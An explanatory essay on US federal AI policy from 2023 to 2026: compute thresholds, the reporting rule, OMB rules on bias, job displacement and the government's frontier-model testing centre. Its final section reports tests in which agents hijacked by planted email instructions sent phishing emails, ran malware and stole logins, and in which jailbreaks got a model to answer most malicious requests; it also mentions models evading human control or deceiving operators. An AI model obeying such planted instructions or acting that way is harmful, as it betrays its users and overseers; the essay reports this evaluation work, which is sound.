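The cluster threshold therefore covers facilities that could train a reportable model in about a month. Heim and Koessler give the speed of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, as 312 trillion operations a second, so a cluster would need about 320,000 of them to reach the threshold. A cluster half that size would fall below it but could still train a reportable model in two months, and the developer would then have to report the model.

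The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, and the same cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes. A developer with about 320 A100s could reach it in a month. The order gives no reason for the lower threshold, but officials may have thought a fairly small specialised model could be dangerous. A model trained only on DNA could cross this threshold without meeting the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, because it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and may not be useful in a wide range of contexts.

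### The argument over compute

Critics object that these thresholds measure the computing power used to train a model, not the danger it poses. A threshold can therefore cover a very large model that is harmless and miss a small one that is good at something dangerous. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede that compute is a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

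The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time as researchers find more efficient methods, so increasingly capable models stay below a fixed threshold. Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds could quickly become obsolete for reasons like this. Heim and Koessler replied that the shift would probably be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust, but they did not think the right adjustment was obvious. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but it also brings smaller developers over it, and if models just above the threshold turn out to pose little risk, that is a reason to raise it.

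Improvements made after the main training run are a harder problem for the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. Yet the compute for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) is usually around 1 percent of the main run, and was 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Even with another 14 percent, the 405-billion-parameter model above would total only about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. But if the improvements were worth a fivefold increase in compute, it would perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁶, nearly twice the threshold, and its developer would still not have to report it.

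Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model do more computing on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none attached any obligation to inference, the computing a model does when people use it. This objection has become more serious since 2023, because a threshold based only on training can miss a growing share of what makes a system capable.

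The main reply is that a threshold only needs to identify which models the government should examine. Heim and Koessler describe it as an initial filter, followed by tests that decide which safeguards are appropriate. Capability tests and user counts are better measures of danger, but they come too late to be the filter, because the tests require a finished model and the counts require a released one. A company can estimate training compute before it starts. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Developers also have a reason not to evade the threshold, since cutting compute to stay under it will generally leave them with a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, the burden falls on companies that can afford it.

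*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly attributes the popularity of thresholds to how easily, "albeit imperfectly", they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Even *Beyond Training* accepts them as a useful first screen at the training stage and objects mainly to relying on them for what happens afterwards.

The reply is mostly convincing for the 2023 order, because companies whose models crossed the threshold only had to report to the government. Missing a dangerous model, which the government might then hear nothing about, was a much worse mistake than giving a rich company extra paperwork for a harmless one, so the order's threshold was probably too high. The EU set its threshold ten times lower, even though it attached heavier duties, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. The reply would be much weaker if the government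 had used compute alone to ban models or decide what safeguards they needed.

In June 2026, the Trump administration created its own category, the covered frontier model, and chose a classified test of hacking capability for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The unfinished reporting rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The department therefore used the reporting requirement at least once. The companies' answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act.

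The bureau then tried to make the reports routine. Under the rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was training a model above the threshold, acquiring a large enough cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

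The questions would cover the order's three topics and anything else about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. This fourth topic could have let the bureau ask about almost any catastrophic risk.

The bureau also revised the thresholds. It kept the limit of 10²⁶ operations, but biological models would get a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, which a company might have avoided by spreading them over two sites. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, and the bureau said this should count as two operations. Otherwise, a company could count it as one and report a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations as half that, which is below the limit.

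The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. It also acknowledged that the 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

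Because the bureau based the rule on a law about defence production, it had to explain why the reports mattered to the defence industry. It first argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would need to build these models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models would be available, reliable and safe from attack. It then discussed the possibility that hostile states or other groups would use the models to develop weapons.

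The reporting duty arose from worries about bioweapons and AI systems escaping human control, but it was legally a survey of military suppliers. That legal basis probably did as much as the definition to separate catastrophic risk from other concerns, because officials would have struggled to justify asking companies about biased hiring tools or lost jobs under the same law.

The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

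### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. The revocation was a single clause in Executive Order 14148's long list of Biden orders, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* identifies as section 2(ggg). It covered the whole order, including the sections on workers and civil rights as well as the definition of a dual-use foundation model and the thresholds.

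Revoking the order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. In Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, Trump told his advisers to review all the resulting policies, regulations and other actions. The revocation also left the Defense Production Act unchanged, and the president had delegated the Act's information-gathering power to the Commerce Department through a separate, older order. The department could still have surveyed AI developers, but it was no longer instructed to.

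## Federal policy on bias and jobs before and after January 2025

Much of the federal policy on bias was based on documents other than the 2023 executive order, and Congress had required part of it by statute. Federal policy on jobs consisted mostly of reports and advice.

### Principles and enforcement on bias

The Biden administration set out its thinking on bias in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) listed five protections that people should have: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated systems.

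They defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impacts" matters because software can disadvantage a group unintentionally. A possible example is the name-checking model in the 2016 report, which wrongly classified members of a small minority as fake because their names were rare.

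The officials also applied the protections to any automated system, whether or not it used AI, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, since simple tools can do the same harm. A year later, President Biden used training compute to identify models that might be catastrophically dangerous. Size hardly matters for bias, because even a formula with a dozen variables can lead a lender to unfairly refuse someone a mortgage.

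The Blueprint was not binding and stated near the front that it did not constitute government policy. In a post about it, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy suggested that workers could use it to argue for better conditions, but none of its five protections is about job loss from automation.

The agencies that enforce civil rights and consumer law did have binding powers. In April 2023 the Justice Department's civil rights division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that existing law applied to automated systems. They warned about unrepresentative data, models too opaque to check, and developers who misjudge how their customers will use a tool. They added no new duties, but made clear to companies that blaming the software would not be a defence.

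### Rules for the government's own AI

In 2020, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, including how to reduce bias. It repeated the instruction in 2022, when OMB had still not issued a memorandum. The 2023 executive order then told OMB to draw minimum practices from the Blueprint and other sources. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces this history and finds some of the Blueprint's sentences in the memorandum that followed. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she has an interest in their legacy, but anyone can check the matching passages.

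In OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on 28 March of that year, officials sorted agencies' uses of AI into two overlapping categories:

- **Rights-impacting AI** produces output that is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services.
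- **Safety-impacting AI** produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

OMB listed AI uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The rights-impacting list included screening job applicants and predicting reoffending, and the safety-impacting list included controlling a dam or a nuclear reactor. Medical diagnosis was on both lists.

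Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet the minimum practices or stop using the system. For both categories, they had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone not involved in its development review the results, and keep monitoring the system.

Agencies had further duties for rights-impacting systems. They had to check whether a system worked worse for some demographic groups and whether seemingly harmless data, such as a postcode, was a proxy for race. They also had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI had led to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer them human review and a way to opt out. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or block critical operations, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from all the requirements.

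OMB's safety-impacting category included potentially catastrophic uses of AI, such as designing hazardous biological agents, but its rules applied only when a federal agency used AI for those purposes. They did not cover a company whose public chatbot might help someone make a pathogen. The 2023 order classed a model as dangerous because of what anyone could do with it, whereas the memorandum's safeguards depended on how an agency used it. The same model might need every safeguard when an agency used it to choose whom to hire, and none when a clerk used it to summarise a meeting.

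OMB's advice on procurement, however, combined the two approaches. It encouraged agencies buying generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models, to ask for red-teaming against discriminatory outputs as well as unsafe and deceptive ones.

### Advice to employers and studies of exposure

In May 2024 the Labor Department published the employer guidance requested in the 2023 order. It urged employers and developers to involve workers in decisions about AI, be open about where they used it, protect workers' data, and support people whose jobs it changed. OMB encouraged federal agencies to draw on the guidance for their own systems, and employment lawyers at Seyfarth (2024) noted that its rules for hiring and personnel systems were broadly in line with what Labor Department and Equal Employment Opportunity Commission officials had been discussing.

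Most of these measures protect people from unfair treatment by an employer. The memorandum covered bias in federal agencies' hiring tools, such as a tool that rejected older applicants. But if a tool did all of an office's work well, the minimum practices offered the staff no help, because replacing them was not discrimination.

In 2024, economists at the White House's Council of Economic Advisers studied displacement by using federal data on what each occupation involves to find jobs with many tasks that AI might do. They separated jobs that need a high level of skill in those tasks from jobs that don't, on the theory that AI will take over the simpler versions first. The analysis identifies which workers are exposed, but like the estimates of 2016, it can't show how many of them will lose their jobs.

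Whether AI puts jobs at risk depends a good deal on demand. *AI Will Displace American Workers* (Frazier, 2024) illustrates this with an argument from Sam Manning of the research group GovAI. If AI lets ten people produce 25 percent more, and their employer can sell 25 percent more, the employer still needs all ten. If it can sell only 10 percent more, it needs 1.10 ÷ 1.25 × 10 = 8.8 of them, and at least one person's job is at risk. The economist David Autor is more hopeful. He thinks AI will create enough new work to make up for the losses, and could help less experienced people do jobs that now require experts.

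Frazier, a legal scholar, thought AI had already begun to displace workers. He pointed to the video game industry, where more than 10,000 people lost their jobs in 2023, partly because studios were adopting generative AI. He conceded that nobody could say how much AI had contributed. The example is weak evidence of the problem's size, but it supports his request that the Bureau of Labor Statistics start measuring the problem. He also wanted an emergency fund for displaced workers, perhaps paid for by taxing AI companies.

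### Twelve risks and no entry for jobs

Frazier was reacting to a list of AI risks from NIST that left out jobs. NIST had published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks (NIST calls this "govern"), works out where a system will operate and whom it might harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage").

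NIST's framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. As Friedler and Selbst point out, an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could follow it and do almost nothing. OMB's memorandum was stricter because it named the effects that agencies had to guard against.

Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, then adapted the framework to generative AI. NIST released their profile on 26 July 2024, partly to carry out the 2023 executive order, according to an archived copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes its twelve risks as ones that are unique to generative AI or that it makes worse:

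- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which includes help with hacking
- intellectual property
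- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts and data from other suppliers

CBRN comes first only because the list is alphabetical. An organisation using the profile would consider bioweapons and bias in the same document, with the same kind of suggested actions for each. Loss of control has no entry of its own, and neither does job loss, an omission that Frazier called shocking.

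There is a fairly good reason for leaving jobs out of NIST's framework. The framework helps organisations deal with what goes wrong in their systems, and workers may lose their jobs because a system works well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because NIST included environmental impacts, and even a model that works perfectly uses electricity.

Frazier argued more broadly that precautions against one risk may not help with another. For example, a switch that shuts down a rogue AI system does not help a profession that AI is replacing. But he thought preparing for job loss might also help with catastrophes, since a relief programme for displaced workers would be useful after an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon.

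### A new president and a speech in Paris

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order. He made it federal policy to sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and he gave OMB 60 days to revise its memorandum. He also used "bias" in a new sense, calling for AI systems free of ideological bias and social agendas.

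Vice President JD Vance explained the new direction at an international AI summit in Paris in February. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. He promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and that the administration would side with workers. He said AI would make people more productive and would not replace them.

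Vance was most dismissive of safety. From this speech alone, a listener would have expected the new administration to give catastrophic risk lower priority than jobs, and perhaps lower than bias.

### One category for rights and safety

OMB published its new memorandum on 3 April 2025. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), officials merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". A use now qualifies if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on any of six things:

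1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. people's chances of getting an education, housing, insurance, credit or a job
3. their use of essential government services
4. their health and physical safety
5. public safety, or infrastructure that the country relies on
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

| Provision | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
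| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 365 days, so 3 April 2026 |
| Systems that fall short | Agency must stop using them | Agency must stop using them |
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Required | Required |
| Checking for worse performance on some demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty; monitoring covers possible violations of civil rights law |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
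| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Small pilot projects | Covered | Exempt under certain conditions |

Both memoranda presume that an AI tool that flags benefit claims as fraudulent needs safeguards. The 2024 memorandum required an agency using such a tool to find out whether it was less accurate for some groups, and to tell people when the tool had flagged their claims. The agency did not have to let them opt out, because OMB made an exception for fraud detection. Under the 2025 memorandum, the agency still has to test the tool, assess its effects and offer human review when appropriate. But it no longer has to tell claimants that AI was involved, and people who don't know that are less likely to question the result.

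Friedler and Selbst are struck by how much OMB kept. The definition of AI is the same, and agencies must still have a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of their AI systems, and stop using systems that fall short. Friedler and Selbst attribute this mainly to the needs of a large government. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB could not write separate rules for each, so someone had to turn general principles into instructions that would fit them all. The statutes of 2020 and 2022 also still required guidance, and some of the same officials had worked on AI policy for both presidents.

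The new text is about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words, so it is hard to tell which cuts were meant to change policy and which were only editorial. Merging the categories gave OMB less reason to repeat instructions. Friedler and Selbst still think OMB weakened the protection against discrimination on purpose, because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the text. Two other changes support their view. In 2024 OMB counted outputs with "a discriminatory effect" as a source of risk, but in 2025 it counted only outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". Agencies also no longer have to correct disparities that cause harmful bias but break no law.

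The new memorandum slightly expands protections for workers. It keeps decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal in federal jobs on the list of presumed high-impact uses, and adds the reassignment of workers to new tasks or teams. It still sets no safeguard for workers whom an agency replaces entirely.

### Two meanings of bias

The narrower wording matters more because of Executive Order 14281, which Trump signed in April 2025. In it he rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful discrimination if it disadvantages one group much more than others without justification. The other main theory, disparate treatment, covers treating people differently because of their group. Disparate impact is much more useful for many algorithmic cases because, as in the rare-name example, nobody intends to disadvantage anyone.

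Trump claimed that disparate impact violates the Constitution. Friedler and Selbst correctly reply that this is not current law. Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But the president can tell federal agencies to stop bringing such cases, and few rejected job applicants can match the agencies' resources for investigating software.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what he called "woke AI". It required agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treated diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology that distorts models' answers. Agencies had to put these requirements into contracts, and a vendor that broke them could have to pay for taking its model out of service.

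Both Biden and Trump used federal purchasing to act against what they called bias. Biden's officials worried about people being wrongly refused jobs or benefits, whereas Trump's order concerns political slant in chatbots' answers. The government has good reason not to buy a slanted chatbot. But a model could pass every test of political neutrality and still do badly at ranking job applicants from a small minority, so progress on one problem doesn't replace work on the other.

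In December 2025 Trump extended the argument to the states in an order against state AI laws. He singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and claimed that it might force models to give false answers.

### What the AI Action Plan did with each concern

The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the order against "woke AI". The Plan has three parts, on speeding up innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Like the 2016 reports, it consists of recommendations to agencies, but the president who ordered it was still in office and could have them carried out.

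| Concern | Main recommendations | Change from the Biden years |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from NIST's framework; buy language models only from developers that keep them free of ideological bias; test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Reversed in large part |
| Jobs | Have the statistical agencies study AI's effects on work; set up a research hub at the Labor Department; retrain displaced workers; encourage employers to pay for AI training | Continued, with more emphasis on skills and less on workers' rights |
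| Frontier-model risk | Test models for national security risks together with their developers; make federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers; fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems | Continued, without compulsory reports |

On bias, the Plan mostly called for removals. Its edit to NIST's framework was narrower than it might sound, because an official could delete every mention of diversity policy and still leave the management of harmful bias on NIST's list of the traits of trustworthy AI.

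The Plan's recommendations on jobs were better than Vance's speech had suggested. The Plan repeated his view that AI would complement workers, but it also recommended retraining displaced workers, which implies that some displacement was expected. Its request that the statistical agencies measure AI's effects was close to what Frazier had wanted a year earlier. The Plan offered much less to people who had already lost their jobs. It left out both the stronger unemployment insurance and the wage insurance that the economists had proposed in 2016.

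America's AI Action Plan still covered the frontier-model risks that had most worried Biden's officials, including CBRN weapons and hacking. Its provision on screening synthetic DNA came almost directly from the 2023 order. But the plan did not restore the requirement that developers report training runs and test results, so the government would learn about new models mainly from developers that chose to cooperate.

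### Did national security save catastrophic risk?

A common explanation for this pattern is that catastrophic risk remained a federal concern after the change of government because officials restated it as a matter of national security. Some evidence supports this. The Plan put the testing of frontier models under national security, and the administration had already removed the word "safety" from the testing centre's name. In 2026, Trump chose a classified hacking test to identify dangerous models, which also fits this explanation.

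Trump revoked the whole 2023 order, including its strongest measure, the reporting requirement. That requirement rested on a law about defence production, so no part of the order had a more explicit link to national security. His administration kept the parts that required less of companies, such as joint testing and research. The burden on companies therefore probably explains which measures survived at least as well as the national security label does.

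A concern could also survive without being presented as a threat to the country's defence. The Plan covered jobs without presenting unemployment that way. OMB kept most of its safeguards for high-impact AI because Congress required guidance and agencies needed instructions. Most of what it cut was the language of equity. Trump had revoked Biden's equity orders on the same day as Biden's order on AI. Bias policy suffered because it was associated with equity, while jobs and bioweapons were not.

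The label seems to have had more influence on which catastrophic risks got attention. Weapons, hacking and Chinese models fit it easily, but loss of control fits less well. The Plan justified research on loss of control partly on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems.

The national security label can also work against other concerns, such as bias. OMB exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices for high-impact AI and left national security systems out of its memorandum. If an agency uses AI in such a system to decide whom to watch or let into the country, the memorandum does not require it to test the system first or offer an appeal.

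## The government's testing centre for advanced models

The Biden administration founded a small centre at NIST in November 2023 to test frontier models, and called it the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration kept the centre but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September. The centre has always depended on companies' cooperation, because it has no power to make them hand over a model or to keep a dangerous one off the market.

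### A mandate that included discrimination

The Commerce Department announced the institute two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, while Secretary Gina Raimondo was at a summit on AI safety in Britain. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), it would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, above all by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, also lists mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among its tasks.

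At the start, one office was supposed to work on both catastrophe and bias, though not on job loss. Bias lost priority almost at once, according to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), which describes the institute's first public workshop that November. Officials proposed several working groups, including one on society and technology. Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, asked them to address discrimination in every group, since it can arise in evaluations and red-teaming as much as anywhere else. They did not, and the society group became one on safety and security. This is one participant's account, and she is an advocate, but it gives some reason to doubt that the change of government alone pushed fairness out.

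### A head of safety with national security duties

In April 2024 Raimondo named five more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make future AI systems serve human interests, and launched the testing project now part of METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models.

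SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) described him as having once predicted a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. The number is not very informative, because it comes from a journalist's paraphrase and has no timescale. But the government had clearly hired someone who took existential risk seriously.

His official duties were more conventional. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* said he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern". Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, would bring in the views of civil society groups, but none of the five appointees' listed duties mentioned discrimination or jobs. Biden's officials were therefore already presenting catastrophic risk as a national security matter when they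 hired their chief tester, before the second Trump administration.

### Access by agreement

To test a model before its release, the institute needed the developer to provide it. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, research ways to evaluate and reduce risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

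The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating. The reporting rule that Commerce proposed two weeks later would have been compulsory, but it would have given the government only descriptions of models. Under the memoranda, government testers could use the models directly and check the developers' claims about them. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes two joint pre-deployment tests by the American and British institutes from this period.

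### Draft guidance on misuse

The institute also wrote voluntary guidance for developers. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second the following January, after comments from more than 70 experts. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advises developers to work out how somemight misuse a model, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public how they do this.

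The central idea is marginal risk, the additional danger that a particular model creates. Suppose a chatbot explains a laboratory technique that could help someone make a pathogen. If the technique is already in textbooks, the chatbot has added little to what a malicious person could do. It has added much more if it can also work out why that person's experiment keeps failing.

The institute acknowledged that this is hard to measure, and its reasons justify caution about every result below. A tester can't realistically imitate a terrorist, because making a volatile substance would be too dangerous. A simple test may make a model look dangerous when a more realistic one would not. Causing harm also usually takes a chain of steps, many of them physical, and controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the model does.

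The guidance covered only deliberate misuse, although the institute quoted the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes models that can evade human control. A footnote excluded accidental harm to public safety, which covers most of what people mean by loss of control. For other risks, the institute referred developers to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and to NIST's general risk framework, which contained the advice on bias. By January 2025, the government's advice on misuse and its advice on discrimination were in separate documents.

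NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the additions to the second draft, including long appendices on hacking and on chemical and biological misuse. The draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order that had prompted it. Comments stayed open until March, but there is no clear sign of a final version.

### "Demonstrable risks"

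The U.S. Department of Commerce removed the word "safety" from the institute's name on 3 June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the mandate he gave the renamed centre was mostly about national security. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

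Other tasks had more to do with competition. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and represent American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

People disagreed about how much had changed. In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Oduro thought the centre had moved further towards national security and industry, and away from the academics and civil society groups it was once meant to work with. Both have a point, because the centre kept testing for national security dangers, which had been Christiano's job, but lost the parts of its 2023 mandate that concerned society more broadly. The testing still relied on voluntary agreements.

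The word "demonstrable" could also exclude some catastrophic risks. Someone has to look for a danger before demonstrating it, and a testing centre is an obvious place to look. Lutnick's "such as" leaves room for other risks, but he did not mention loss of control. He asked the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems, although an American model that deceived its operators would be just as much of a problem.

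Lutnick did not mention fairness. NIST's voluntary framework still covers harmful bias, but NIST staff had less freedom to work on it, according to Metaverse Post's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). It says the administration steered experts away from bias and fairness, and NIST held back several documents that might have conflicted with the new policy. One was a report on a two-day red-teaming exercise in October 2024, in which participants found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. Metaverse Post is a minor outlet, and the exercise belonged to another NIST programme, not to the centre.

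### One evaluation, step by step

The April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good example of how the centre works, because the testers published their method along with the scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* on 1 May.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had published the model's weights, so the testers needed nobody's permission to run it. They ran it on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. A badly configured model scores lower than it should, so they checked their set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

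The testers used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a set way of scoring) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to these in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The hacking benchmark had 285 difficult security challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. Another benchmark, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a software tool in a different programming language. PortBench and the abstract reasoning test were not public, which makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. For hacking and programming, the testers ran each model as an agent, which could use tools and work through a task in many steps, up to a fixed budget.

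Then they compared the results with those of American models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on seven of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a sample) |
| Software (PortBench, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
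| Science (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

DeepSeek's model was close to the American ones on the well-known public tests but far behind on hacking and on the two tests that were not public. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests. Those tests may also have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones, which is surely true of a mathematics test where every score is above 90.

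To combine the results, the testers borrowed a method from school examinations that treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question. Every model gets an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), its chance of success is 50 percent. The testers find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

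The report's main finding was that DeepSeek's model lagged by about eight months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it matched models only two months old. The testers also compared its cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

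This is careful work, but most of it isn't about catastrophe. Mathematics counts as much as hacking towards the overall score, and the testers did not report whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The eight-month figure is very useful to a government judging whether China is catching up, but the hacking results are much more useful for judging whether the model is dangerous.

Testers who judge an agent only by its results can also miss serious mistakes it made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake in the process.

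### Safeguards, hijacking and Chinese models

The centre had tested safeguards more directly in its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private tests that the centre had built with universities and other agencies.

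One group of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than those running on American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

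The testers also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. With a common technique, they got the same DeepSeek model to respond to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This difference matters more to a business that wants its chatbot to refuse such requests than to a determined attacker. NIST staff acknowledged in a later assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are.

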